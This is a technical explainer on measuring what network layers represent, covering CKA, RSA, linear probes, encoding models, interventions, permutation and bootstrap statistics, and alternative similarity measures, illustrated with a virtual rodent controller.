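The numerator of CKA measures how decodable the variable is, but the denominator contains ‖G‖, which grows with everything else the layer carries. Suppose a layer carries speed and head height in orthogonal directions, and the two are uncorrelated across conditions. If both have the same variance, the CKA for speed is 0.71. If the head-height activity triples, the CKA for speed falls to 0.11, although the numerator, fᵀGf, has not changed. Doubling every activation while the noise stays the same makes all the variables easier to decode but leaves every CKA score unchanged.

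Force may be such a variable, since under position control it depends on the gap between a joint's target and current angles. Suppose one unit follows a knee's current angle, which has a standard deviation of 20°, and another follows its target angle. The gap has a standard deviation of 3° and is unrelated to the current angle. Subtracting the first unit from the second gives the gap, and so the force, exactly. But the CKA between the two units and the current angle is 0.99, while the CKA between the two units and the force is 0.01.

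The virtual rodent's policy produces the targets and receives the joint angles, so its layers could carry precise information about force and still score as low as they did. A linear probe for force would show whether they carry that information.

### What CKA implies about readouts

Similarity scores are more closely linked to decoding when they compare two layers. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) take a decoding target that assigns one number to each condition. They find the readout weights that best reproduce this target from each layer, with a penalty for large weights, and then measure how well the two readouts agree. Averaged over many targets and normalised, this agreement is exactly linear CKA.

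The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the targets are uncorrelated between conditions and have equal variance, so the average covers arbitrary assignments of numbers to conditions and does not favour speed or posture. The second is that the penalty applies only to the size of the weights. Such a readout relies mainly on high-variance directions, which can produce a large signal from small weights. If the penalty applies to the strength of the readout's output instead, the same reasoning leads to a different similarity measure, in which the variance of a direction no longer matters.

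Two layers can therefore have a high average similarity even when only one of them encodes a particular variable. For example, posture might account for 95% of a layer's variance and speed for the other 5%, in a direction of its own. If we delete the speed direction from a copy of the layer, a readout can recover speed perfectly from the original but not at all from the copy, yet the CKA between them is 0.999.

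Harvey and colleagues also examine the Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch left after rotating and reflecting one layer's patterns to fit the other's as closely as possible. If that distance is small after suitable normalisation, the two layers' readouts must be similar on average. Similar average readouts guarantee a small distance only when the difference between the layers' tables of inner products is concentrated in a few dimensions. For questions about particular variables, they suggest fixing the targets instead of averaging over all of them. With speed as the target, the comparison would show whether two layers support similar readouts of speed.

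### Linear probes

A linear probe asks about one variable directly. It predicts the variable from a layer's activations h as

ŷ = w·h + b

and the analyst chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise the squared error on training data. The probe can give a large weight to a faint but reliable unit, so the variable need not dominate the distances.

Because a probe is this flexible, it must be tested on data it wasn't trained on. With 128 units and only 50 averaged conditions, a probe can usually reproduce any 50 numbers exactly, including random ones. The analyst should train it on individual moments and test it on moments from other episodes.

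Even good accuracy on new data needs a comparison, because a probe can learn its own rule for the task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes two remedies from language research. In one, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For a moving animal, the analyst could assign each behaviour a random "speed" and check how well a probe predicts it.

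Voita and Titov measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure also reflects how hard it is to learn the rule linking activations to labels. In one layer, accuracy was similar for the real labels (97.5%) and the random control labels (91.9%), but the real labels took 85 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 470.

A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such a failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. In movement, a linear probe could predict stride phase badly in degrees but predict its sine and cosine well.

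Conversely, finding a variable in a layer doesn't show that the network uses it. A layer may hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use. The virtual rodent's joint angles are inputs to its network, so a probe could recover them from many places where they don't affect the movement.

The way an analyst fits the probe affects this risk, as Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show. If one describes a layer by its principal components, the weight on each component is

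w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the variable, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ sets the penalty for large weights, known as a ridge penalty. Without the penalty (λ = 0), a component that hardly varies can get a large weight by accident. Suppose its variance is 0.0001 and its covariance with the variable is also 0.0001. With standardised speeds, that is a correlation of 0.01, which chance easily produces in 10,000 examples. The component gets a weight of 1. With λ/n = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.001, while a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 only drops from 0.5 to 0.45.

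Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, using 8,000 names of people born in the twentieth century. They fitted probes for birth year. Then, in the activity for one person, they replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's. For comparison, they searched for the direction that was best at producing this change.

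| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction chosen by its effect | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe that read the birth year best was useless for changing it, because the error was 13.7 with or without the intervention. Both columns show squared errors, but on different scales. The researchers fitted and evaluated the probes on the same names, which makes the probe without a penalty look more accurate than it is. But they argue that testing on new data may not reveal the problem, because a covariance can recur in every sample even if the network never uses it.

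RSA misses a variable that accounts for little of the variance, while an unregularised probe can pick up faint activity that has no effect. A ridge penalty reduces the probe's error, but too strong a penalty made the directions it found less effective again. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty based on the results of interventions.

### Encoding models

An encoding model reverses the prediction. It predicts the activity of each unit from measured variables:

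U = MW

M has one row per condition or moment and one column per variable, W holds the weights, and U is the predicted activity. The analyst fits W on part of the data and computes, on the rest,

R² = 1 − (squared prediction error) / (squared activity)

where each unit's activity has its mean removed. As in variance partitioning, the gain in R² from adding speed to a model with posture and force shows how much of the activity speed explains beyond the other two.

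In the encoding analysis of the two knee units, the knee angle alone explains 98.9% of their combined variance, and adding the gap explains the remaining 1.1%. Yet a probe recovers the gap perfectly from the same units. The encoding result is correct that the gap accounts for little of the activity, but an analyst who took R² as a measure of importance would dismiss the quantity that determines the force.

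Encoding models have an advantage when a variable affects only a few units, because they give an R² for each unit, whereas an RDM combines all the units. But the model must include the variable in the right form. If a unit is most active at medium speeds, a linear fit to speed may explain almost none of its activity. Adding a predictor to the model for each range of speeds would reveal the relation.

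Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that the penalty on an encoding model's weights is also part of the hypothesis. An unpenalised model tests only whether the activity can be built from the variables using any weights. Adding a penalty also assumes how strongly each variable is likely to be represented. For example, if head height is converted from centimetres to millimetres, the same activity needs a smaller weight, which is penalised less. The conversion therefore changes a penalised model but not an unpenalised one.

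### Reweighting a layer's directions

Reweighted RSA also compares distances, but the analyst first stretches some directions of the layer and shrinks others. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) used it in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* to test whether image networks had the right features in the wrong proportions. They compared nine networks with brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures.

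For each layer, they found the 100 largest principal components in its responses to 3,020 other pictures. They built one RDM from each component and looked for the non-negative weighted sum of these RDMs that best matched human inferior temporal cortex. They fitted the weights on some people and pictures and tested them on others, holding out 12 pictures and five people each time.

Before this fitting, every layer scored significantly below the highest score possible given the differences between people. Afterwards, five of the nine networks had at least one layer that was no longer significantly below that limit. On average, fitting improved the match by 124%, while training the networks to recognise objects had improved it by 57%. The layers already made many of the distinctions that mattered in the brain, but gave them different amounts of variance than the brain did.

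The same procedure works with a speed or force RDM as the target. In the knee example, the smaller of the two principal components follows the gap almost exactly, and putting all the weight on it raises the CKA for force from 0.01 to 0.99. A low ordinary score and a high reweighted score would mean that the layer contains the variable but other things dominate its geometry.

Reweighting cannot rotate the components, so if each one mixes speed and posture, no choice of weights separates the two. Keeping only the largest components can also discard the variable of interest, so for a layer of 128 units it makes sense to keep them all. The analyst must then hold out whole conditions, since 50 conditions are few for fitting up to 128 weights. After reweighting, the score no longer describes the layer's own geometry, and a profile of such scores by depth gives much the same information as a set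 of probes.

### What activations alone cannot show

The methods so far use only activations and measured variables, which don't determine how the rest of the network uses a layer. For example, two networks can be identical up to a certain layer, but one can have all of that layer's outgoing weights along the speed direction set to zero. If both process the same recorded input, RSA, CKA, probes and encoding models give identical results for that layer, although only the network with those weights intact can use the layer's speed information.

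Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about how further training would change a network. An update to the output layer's weights depends on the activations entering that layer and on the errors at the outputs. Suppose two tasks produce the same activations but have no answer labels in common. Their errors occur at different outputs, so training on them changes different weights. Sweeney proves that for any measure computed only from activations, there are two such tasks that get the same score as a task compared with itself, although their updates have nothing in common. No formula can therefore convert a CKA score into the similarity of the updates.

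The proof covers updates to the output layer, given a shared set of outputs. It doesn't show that activations are useless for predicting what a network will learn, and Sweeney explicitly does not claim that CKA is uninformative in general. In tests on a language model, the aim was to pick the training task that would help most with another task. When the prompts were identical and only the answer words differed, activation similarity picked the best task 20% of the time, which is chance, while a measure that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. Across 100 ordinary kinds of text, the two measures did about equally well, at 46.3% and 45.7%.

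### Changing the activity and watching the movement

The most direct way to find out whether a network uses a variable is to change the activity that carries it. An analyst who has found a direction v for speed, with length 1, can shift the activity along it or remove it:

Shift: h′ = h + αv

Remove: h′ = h − (h·v)v

α sets the size and sign of the shift along the direction. If the animal speeds up for positive α and slows down for negative α while its posture and route stay much the same, the direction influences speed. This test is more specific than the silencing in the virtual rodent study, which held whole units at their averages and so disturbed everything those units carried. Shifts of the same size in random directions show how much any disturbance changes the movement.

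Removing one direction is a poor test of whether the network needs the variable. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained probes on networks that tracked a changing state, such as whether the number of ones so far in a string was odd or even. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. In one case, the first probe reached 0.987 and the new one reached 0.988.

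When two units in a layer both equal the variable, a probe may read only the first. Removing that unit ruins performance if later layers also read it, but has no effect if they read the second. The variable remains in the second unit either way, so neither result shows whether the network could do without the variable.

Jiang instead removed one probe direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Removing the probe directions lowered accuracy in the two pretrained networks by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 3%. In one of these networks, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. In every pretrained network, the probe was also most accurate several layers after the one where removing its direction did the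 most damage. The layer where a variable is easiest to read may therefore not be the one where the network depends on it most.

Large changes can also push a layer into states that never occur in normal operation, where the responses of later layers may reveal little about their usual work. If the speed coordinate of a layer normally lies between −2 and 2, a shift to 10 might make the rat fall over whether or not the network uses that coordinate to set the rat's speed. Large changes can make an intervention less precise too, as in the digit experiment, where extremely large changes also altered answers about the other feature.

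Swapping in real values, as Emneby and colleagues did with birth years, keeps each coordinate within its normal range. For the rodent, the analyst could take the speed coordinate from a fast moment and insert it into a slow moment with a similar posture. The postures should be similar because two values can each be normal but never occur together. An intervention can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing a subspace moved the output as if a feature had changed, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

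A moving body makes interventions harder to interpret. If an intervention speeds the rat up, its sensory input changes and the network may correct the speed, so the first few time steps are the best evidence of a direct effect. The motor commands are also partly random, so runs with and without the intervention should use the same random draws. In the virtual rodent, the policy receives sensory input from the body directly, so removing posture information from the core might change nothing even if the core normally supplies some of it.

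### Which test answers which question?

| Question | Suitable test | A positive result shows | A negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the variable dominate the layer's geometry? | RSA or CKA | The conditions are arranged by the variable or by something correlated with it | Other variables dominate; this one may still be present and in use |
| Can a simple readout recover the variable? | Linear probe on new episodes, with a control task | The layer contains the information in linear form, whether or not the network uses it | This probe could not recover it; it may be there in nonlinear form |
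| How much activity does the variable explain beyond others? | Encoding models with and without it | It improves the prediction of some units' activity | It adds little in the form tested, though a readout may still recover it |
| Does the layer contain the variable in the wrong proportions? | Reweighted RSA on new conditions | Stretching some directions brings out the variable's geometry | No weighting of these components reproduces it |
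| Can the variable's direction change the movement? | Shifts or swaps within the normal range | The direction influences the movement in this state of the body | The direction may be wrong, the network may compensate, or it may not use the variable here |
| Does the network need the information in this layer? | Repeated removal, compared with random directions | The movement depends on the removed directions, which may also carry other variables | The network manages without the linear form; it may use a nonlinear form or another route |

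## How sure can one be that one layer beats another?

Suppose one layer scores 0.45 for speed and the next scores 0.38. Different behaviours, another recording or a newly trained network would give different scores, and the order might change. Standard significance tests understate this uncertainty because they treat every distance in an RDM as an independent observation. Fifty conditions give 1,225 distances, but the analyst has sampled only 50 conditions, each of which contributes to 49 distances.

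For example, suppose a unit's activation and the animal's speed are normally distributed and vary independently over 50 conditions. If the 1,225 distances in each RDM were independent, the Pearson correlation between the two RDMs would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 around zero. It is actually about 0.065, because a condition with an extreme value is far from nearly all the others. A textbook test at the 5% level would therefore give a false match nearly 40% of the time. Whitening the similarity accounts for the error that distances share, but not for the choice of conditions.

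### Relabelling the conditions

A permutation test takes the dependence into account. The analyst keeps the layer RDM as it is and shuffles the condition labels of the variable RDM, so that rearing might get the speed of walking. Each row moves together with its column, which keeps the distances within the RDM consistent with one another. The analyst then recomputes the score and repeats this many times. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the p-value as

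p = (1 + b) / (K + 1)

where K is the number of random relabellings and b is how many of them score at least as high as the true labels. If none of 999 relabellings does, p is 0.001.

Four conditions allow only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 labellings, including the true one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. In the four-behaviour example, the p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08, because two labellings give the top score of 0.94. Rearing and grooming both have a speed of zero, so swapping them leaves the speed RDM unchanged. Five conditions allow 120 labellings.

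A significant result only rejects the hypothesis that the layer and the variable are unrelated. Schütt and colleagues call this a low bar in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, because physically similar conditions tend to be similar in all representations. The test also doesn't compare layers. A p-value of 0.01 in one layer and 0.20 in the next doesn't show that the first layer matches speed better. If the analyst reports only the best layer, they must apply each relabelling to all layers before taking the maximum, as in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

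### Comparing two layers

To compare two layers, the analyst needs to know how uncertain the difference between their scores is. Bootstrapping estimates this by treating the measured conditions as a stand-in for all the conditions that could have occurred. The analyst draws 50 conditions at random from the 50 measured, with replacement, so some appear repeatedly and others not at all. A typical sample contains about 32 different conditions. The analyst scores both layers on this sample, records the difference, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of these differences estimates the standard error of the original difference. Both layers must be scored on the same samples, because a sample that favours speed tends to raise both scores, and much of that rise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

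In brain research, the results also depend on which people or animals take part, so Schütt and colleagues resample subjects as well as conditions. Doing both at once counts the measurement noise three times. They correct this by combining the variances from three bootstraps. Apart from small-sample factors, the correction is

V = 2(V_conditions + V_subjects) − V_both

If conditions contribute 9 to the variance, subjects 4 and noise 1, the three bootstraps give 10, 5 and 16 on average. The formula then gives 2 × 15 − 16 = 14, the correct total.

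Schütt and colleagues tested what happens when an analysis ignores the choice of conditions. They simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 conditions, but each simulated study used only a small sample of these. With tests that accounted only for variation between subjects, up to 60% of studies found one model better, when only 5% should have. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because it made the estimates more precise only for the sampled conditions. When the tests also resampled conditions, the rate stayed below 5%.

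Schütt and colleagues simulated brain scans from an image-recognition network, a task that resembles the search for the best layer. They generated the scans from one layer and tested which of the network's 12 processing steps matched them best. With the corrected bootstrap, a wrong step significantly beat the right one in only 0.3% of simulations. The estimated uncertainty was accurate with at least 40 conditions and 20 subjects. It was too large with fewer conditions, which is cautious, but too small with very few subjects. Schütt and colleagues note that errors would be more common if the candidates were more alike, as neighbouring layers of a controller may well be.

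The bootstrap assumes that the conditions are a random sample from a larger population. The virtual rodent's 50 clusters are not, because k-means places them to cover the whole recording. Resampling whole episodes and repeating the clustering each time would be better. Sometimes there is no larger population, as in Schütt and colleagues' example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers. A fixed list of behaviours can be treated the same way if the claim is only about those behaviours.

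### How high could the score have been?

Even the correct variable would score below 1 if the layer RDM is noisy or differs between subjects. The noise ceiling estimates what this score would be. Its upper bound is the average score of the single RDM that best matches all the subjects' RDMs, so no model can beat it. For the lower bound, the analyst builds this RDM from all subjects but one, scores it on the remaining subject, and averages the scores after leaving out each subject in turn. A variable that scores clearly below the lower bound leaves out something the subjects share. One that reaches it may still be wrong, but showing this would take more data.

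Two layers can have different noise ceilings. Suppose the first layer scores 0.60 for speed and the lower bound of its ceiling is 0.62, while the second scores 0.65 and its lower bound is 0.95. The second layer has the higher score, but speed accounts for nearly all the reproducible geometry in the first layer and leaves much of the second layer's unexplained.

Reweighted RSA requires holding out conditions, which leaves fewer distances for the score. With 50 conditions in five groups of ten, each test group has 45 distances, so the score uses only 225 of the 1,225 distances and depends on how the conditions are grouped. Schütt and colleagues use two random groupings for each bootstrap draw, which lets them estimate the extra variation from grouping and subtract it.

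### What takes the place of subjects?

For artificial networks, the closest equivalent of a subject is a separately trained network. Researchers train the same design several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the random events during training. Episodes from one network are more like repeated recordings of one subject. More episodes make the result for that network more precise, but they don't show what another network of the same design would do.

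Suppose the policy's score minus the core's is 0.12, 0.03, −0.05, 0.09 and 0.01 in five trained networks. In the first network, the error estimated from episodes might be only 0.01, so the policy would seem clearly better. Across the five networks, the average difference is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, which gives a p-value of about 0.25. Someone who studied only the first network could correctly conclude that its policy matched the variable better than its core, but not that this design generally produces such a difference.

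How much networks differ depends partly on their training data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate noisy data sets that followed the same underlying rule. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between the directions that the two networks learn. If n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs and n is greater than d,

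ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(n/d − 1))

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is here the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. When the two variances are equal, ρ is 0.80 with five examples per input, 0.50 with two, and 0.09 with 1.1. Below one example per input, a different formula applies and agreement rises again somewhat. Agreement is lowest where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example. In nonlinear networks, including ones trained on real data, Umar and Laio also found that agreement rose with SNR and was lowest near this point.

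Their "sample size" is the amount of training data, not the number of conditions in an RSA, and they compared networks by whether the same inputs are neighbours in each, not by CKA. They found that networks that perform better do not necessarily share more neighbours. Five virtual rats that all run well could therefore still have different geometries, so good performance does not remove the need to compare several seeds.

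### Slow signals match by chance

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (2020), Harris points out that many brain signals drift slowly, so standard tests can find significant correlations between completely unrelated signals. The tests assume independent samples, but neighbouring moments in these continuous recordings are nearly identical, and relabelling does not solve this problem.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same uncertainty. For two signals whose correlation with their own past fades exponentially, it is about

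N_eff = N × (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

where N is the number of time steps and φ₁ and φ₂ are each signal's correlation with itself one step earlier. Ten minutes at 50 steps per second gives 30,000 steps. If both signals fade over about five seconds, φ is 0.996 and the effective sample size is only 120. If they fade over 0.2 seconds, it is about 3,000. The virtual rodent's slow core and faster policy differed in a similar way.

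The problem is worse for RSA because the error biases scores upward. Two unrelated drifting signals are as likely to correlate negatively as positively, but their RDMs tend to correlate positively, because moments close in time are similar in both signals. Suppose a layer's 128 units and 30 movement features all fluctuate independently for ten minutes, and each moment is a condition. With squared Euclidean distances, the Pearson correlation between the RDMs averages about 0.2 if the fluctuations fade over five seconds, but about 0.01 if they fade over 0.2 seconds. A slow layer can therefore appear to match slow features that are unrelated to it. Averaging scores across many such recordings does not remove this bias.

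Clustering reduces the problem if each cluster combines moments from many separate episodes. But a cluster of slow movements may consist of a few long stretches, and two clusters from the same part of a recording will be close together in any layer whose activity changes slowly. The virtual rodent study's 25 trials per task help, but the core's match to slow kinematics is still the result most vulnerable to this error.

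Relabelling individual moments destroys their order in time, so it makes chance scores look too low. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require interchangeable samples. A better test keeps each signal's time course and breaks only the link between the signals. Harris recommends three ways of doing this:

- **Session permutation** pairs the layer's activity in one episode with the movements from another. The Transmitter describes this as an option for spontaneous behaviour, which the experimenter did not generate at random.
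- **The pseudosession method** works for a variable that the experimenter generates at random, such as the slope of the ground. The analyst generates new random sequences in the same way and scores the recorded activity against them.
- **A linear shift** moves one signal in time relative to the other. It is the fallback when neither of the other methods is possible.

Harris gives a strict version of the shift test in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020). The analyst shifts one signal by every number of steps from −N to N. To be significant at level α, the unshifted score must rank among the top α(N + 1) scores. With N = 99 and α = 0.05, it must be among the best five of 199. One of the signals must be stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not change during the recording. The range of shifts should also be much longer than the slow fluctuations, or the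 shifted scores will hardly differ from the original.

Session permutation suits simulated animals best, because more episodes are easy to run. Swapping episodes only within a task also keeps task identity from being counted as a match to slow movement, because the swapped data will score as high as the real data if the core represents only the current task. But the test will also miss a real match to anything that unfolds identically in every episode.

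All these tests work with any measure of association, including CKA and RSA scores. The analyst repeats the clustering and averaging for each shifted or swapped recording. *Tests for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) extends the approach to repeated recordings that are not stationary, and to tests that hold a third variable constant. However, nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often slow layers match slow movement features by chance in RSA or CKA.

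### Wider layers get higher CKA scores

The chance level of CKA is a problem even when the conditions are independent, because it rises with the number of units as well as with the size of the feature set. With 50 conditions, the chance formula for random data, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) also quote in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, gives these values:

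| Units in the layer | CKA with 30 unrelated features | CKA with an unrelated layer of the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

A layer of 500 units would therefore beat a layer of 50 units by 0.15 for a movement variable that neither represents. The bias arises because CKA includes each condition's inner product with itself, which is never negative in either table. A rank correlation between RDMs without their diagonals does not have this bias, since its average over all relabellings is exactly zero.

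In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) found the same effect in real data when they compared two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures. Ordinary CKA rose over the layers of both networks, even when they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields outside the head, the real and shuffled scores were equal. Without the shuffled control, an analyst could have mistaken the rise for evidence that later layers match the brain better.

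Debiased CKA removes the self-comparisons and adjusts the centring accordingly. Its scores can be slightly negative, and in Murphy and colleagues' tests they were close to zero for random and shuffled data. For the real, unshuffled data, the scores showed a small positive match for the brain scans and none for magnetoencephalography.

The usual debiasing corrects for having few conditions, but not for recording only some of the units. Chun and colleagues show that it then underestimates similarity, by a factor of about

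1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the activity of each full population. Two recordings that each sample 50 neurons from the same 100-dimensional population should score 1 but will score about 0.34. Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling. The correction for sampling units matters for comparisons with neurons, but usually not for a complete network layer, where the analyst has every unit.

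Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove its bias entirely. A related squared distance between the two tables of inner products does have one. The error in estimating that distance depends on both the number of conditions and the number of sampled neurons, so adding more of only one eventually stops helping. They recommend bootstrapping conditions and neurons together, unless the distance is close to zero, where the bootstrap is unreliable and a permutation test is better.

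Gröger and colleagues instead rescale any score using its own relabelled data:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is the value that only 5% of relabelled scores exceed. The calibrated score is (CKA − threshold) / (1 − threshold), with negative results set to zero. Suppose a wide layer has a CKA of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.60, while a narrow layer has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.46. Their calibrated scores are 0.15 and 0.26, so the narrow layer now ranks higher. When Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45.

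The virtual rodent's core and policy layers can have different chance levels even though they all have 128 units. If a layer's activity varies mostly along a few directions, the effective number of dimensions replaces the number of units in the chance formula. With 50 conditions and a feature set of 10 effective dimensions, a layer with 20 effective dimensions would score 0.22 by chance, and a layer with 5 would score 0.12. Comparing core and policy therefore requires debiased scores or a separate chance level for each layer.

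## What other measures compare two representations, and what does each ignore?

Every similarity measure ignores some changes to a layer. Rank-based RSA with Euclidean distances, for example, ignores rotations of the activity patterns, changes in overall scale, and any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order. Other measures ignore different changes, which is the main reason they can give different results for the same two layers.

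In the four-behaviour example, multiplying unit 2 by ten changed which variable the layer seemed to track. The table compares the original layer with that altered copy:

| Measure | What it ignores, apart from shifts of the whole set of patterns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | Any linear change that can be undone | 1.00 |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.68 |
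| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | The same, and distortions that keep the order of the distances | 0.46 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection and overall scale | 0.39 |

Only canonical correlation treats the original and the copy as the same. The other three measures give lower scores, but these are on different scales, so their order means little. If the analyst instead doubles every activation or rotates the patterns, all four measures give 1.00.

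### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in one layer and a weighted sum of the units in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the conditions:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums Xw and Yv that correlate most strongly, where X and Y are the two tables of activations and w and v are the weights. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower table has no directions left. Analysts usually report the average of the correlations or of their squares. Stretching or mixing the units doesn't change these correlations, as long as no direction disappears, because the weights can compensate.

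If the second table holds only one variable, CCA is equivalent to a linear probe with no penalty, scored on the data it was fitted to. In the example, the original layer has a canonical correlation of 1.00 with speed and 0.99 with head height. RSA gave −0.09 for head height because unit 2 varies little, but CCA can give that unit a large weight.

But the 0.99 is weak evidence. With two units and four conditions, random activations would explain two thirds of the variance in head height on average. With enough units, any such probe would normally reach a correlation of exactly 1 for any variable. Kornblith and colleagues proved a more general result. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between two layers if, in each layer, no condition's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many units as conditions.

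Two variants of CCA reduce the problem by taking variance into account. Singular vector CCA keeps only a layer's largest principal components before applying CCA. This can discard a variable that the network computes perfectly, as happened to the hard digit feature when Lampinen and colleagues kept only the largest components. Projection-weighted CCA instead gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

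CCA also identifies the shared directions, which an RSA score does not. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) applied both methods to brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of scenes. They used RSA to locate the regions where people shared a geometry, then used a nonlinear form of CCA to extract the dimensions those people had in common.

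### How CKA can move when the function does not

CKA squares the variances of a layer's directions, so a direction with 95% of the variance outweighs one with 5% by 361 to 1. A few extreme conditions can therefore dominate the score.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is at −1 in 25 slow conditions and at +1 in 25 fast ones, while the second stays at 0. In a copy of the layer, the second unit rises to 10 in one condition. If the next layer gives that unit no weight, the two networks behave identically, but the CKA between the layers is only 0.47. Rank-based RSA gives 0.91, because only 49 of the 1,225 distances involve the changed condition and ranks limit how much each distance counts.

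*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) showed that shifting part of the data can change CKA substantially while the classes remain just as easy to separate. It also showed that the CKA scores of trained networks can be manipulated without much change in what the networks do. CKA can also stay high when information is lost. In an earlier example, deleting the only direction that carries speed left a CKA of 0.999, although a readout could no longer recover speed.

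### Procrustes distance

Procrustes analysis rotates and reflects one layer's patterns until they lie as close as possible to the other's:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖

Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. The analyst first centres both tables, scales them to the same overall size, and adds columns of zeros to the narrower one. There is an exact solution, which gives a similarity of

‖XᵀY‖\* / (‖X‖ × ‖Y‖)

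where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. These values measure how strongly the two layers vary together along each matched pair of directions. CKA squares the same values before adding them, so Procrustes gives small directions more influence. In the example with the deleted speed direction, Procrustes similarity is 0.975. Expressed as angles, where 0° means identical and 90° means nothing in common, the deletion moves the layer by 13° under Procrustes and by 3° under CKA.

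The Procrustes angle is a true distance, so the distance from layer A to layer C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Many clustering methods rely on this property. The angle computed from linear CKA also has it, but 1 minus a rank correlation does not. Procrustes also puts the patterns of several networks into the same orientation, so an analyst with five trained copies of a controller can average those patterns into a typical layer. Distances of this kind are called shape metrics. Other versions allow only a reordering of the units, or allow any linear map.

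RSA and Procrustes can disagree completely when the conditions are almost equally far apart. Suppose the distances between three behaviours are 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 in one layer and 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 in another. RSA with a rank correlation gives −1.00, while the Procrustes similarity is above 0.999. Procrustes is the better measure here, since the three behaviours form nearly identical triangles in the two layers.

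Procrustes similarity is less useful for comparing a layer with speed, because anything the layer encodes besides speed lowers the score. The original four-behaviour layer scores 0.97 with speed and 0.51 with head height.

### Topological RSA

Exact distances may say little about what a layer does. Once two behaviours are far enough apart for the next layer to distinguish them, moving them further apart may change nothing, and differences between very small distances may be mostly noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, therefore compress both ends of the scale. With a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u, each distance d becomes

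- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d lies between l and u
- 1 if d ≥ u.

With l = 1 and u = 3, the distances from running to the other behaviours in the four-behaviour layer all become 1, the walk–rear distance becomes 0.21, and the other two become 0. The other three behaviours now form a chain of neighbours, and running is separate from them. The rest of the analysis is the same as in ordinary RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte set the thresholds as percentiles so that they are comparable between RDMs with different units.

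A further version replaces each distance with the length of the shortest path through neighbouring conditions. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 conditions arranged in a figure of eight. They compare a curve that crosses itself in the middle with one whose two strands just miss each other. The RDMs are nearly the same, but the shortest paths differ for many pairs of conditions because the crossing provides a shortcut.

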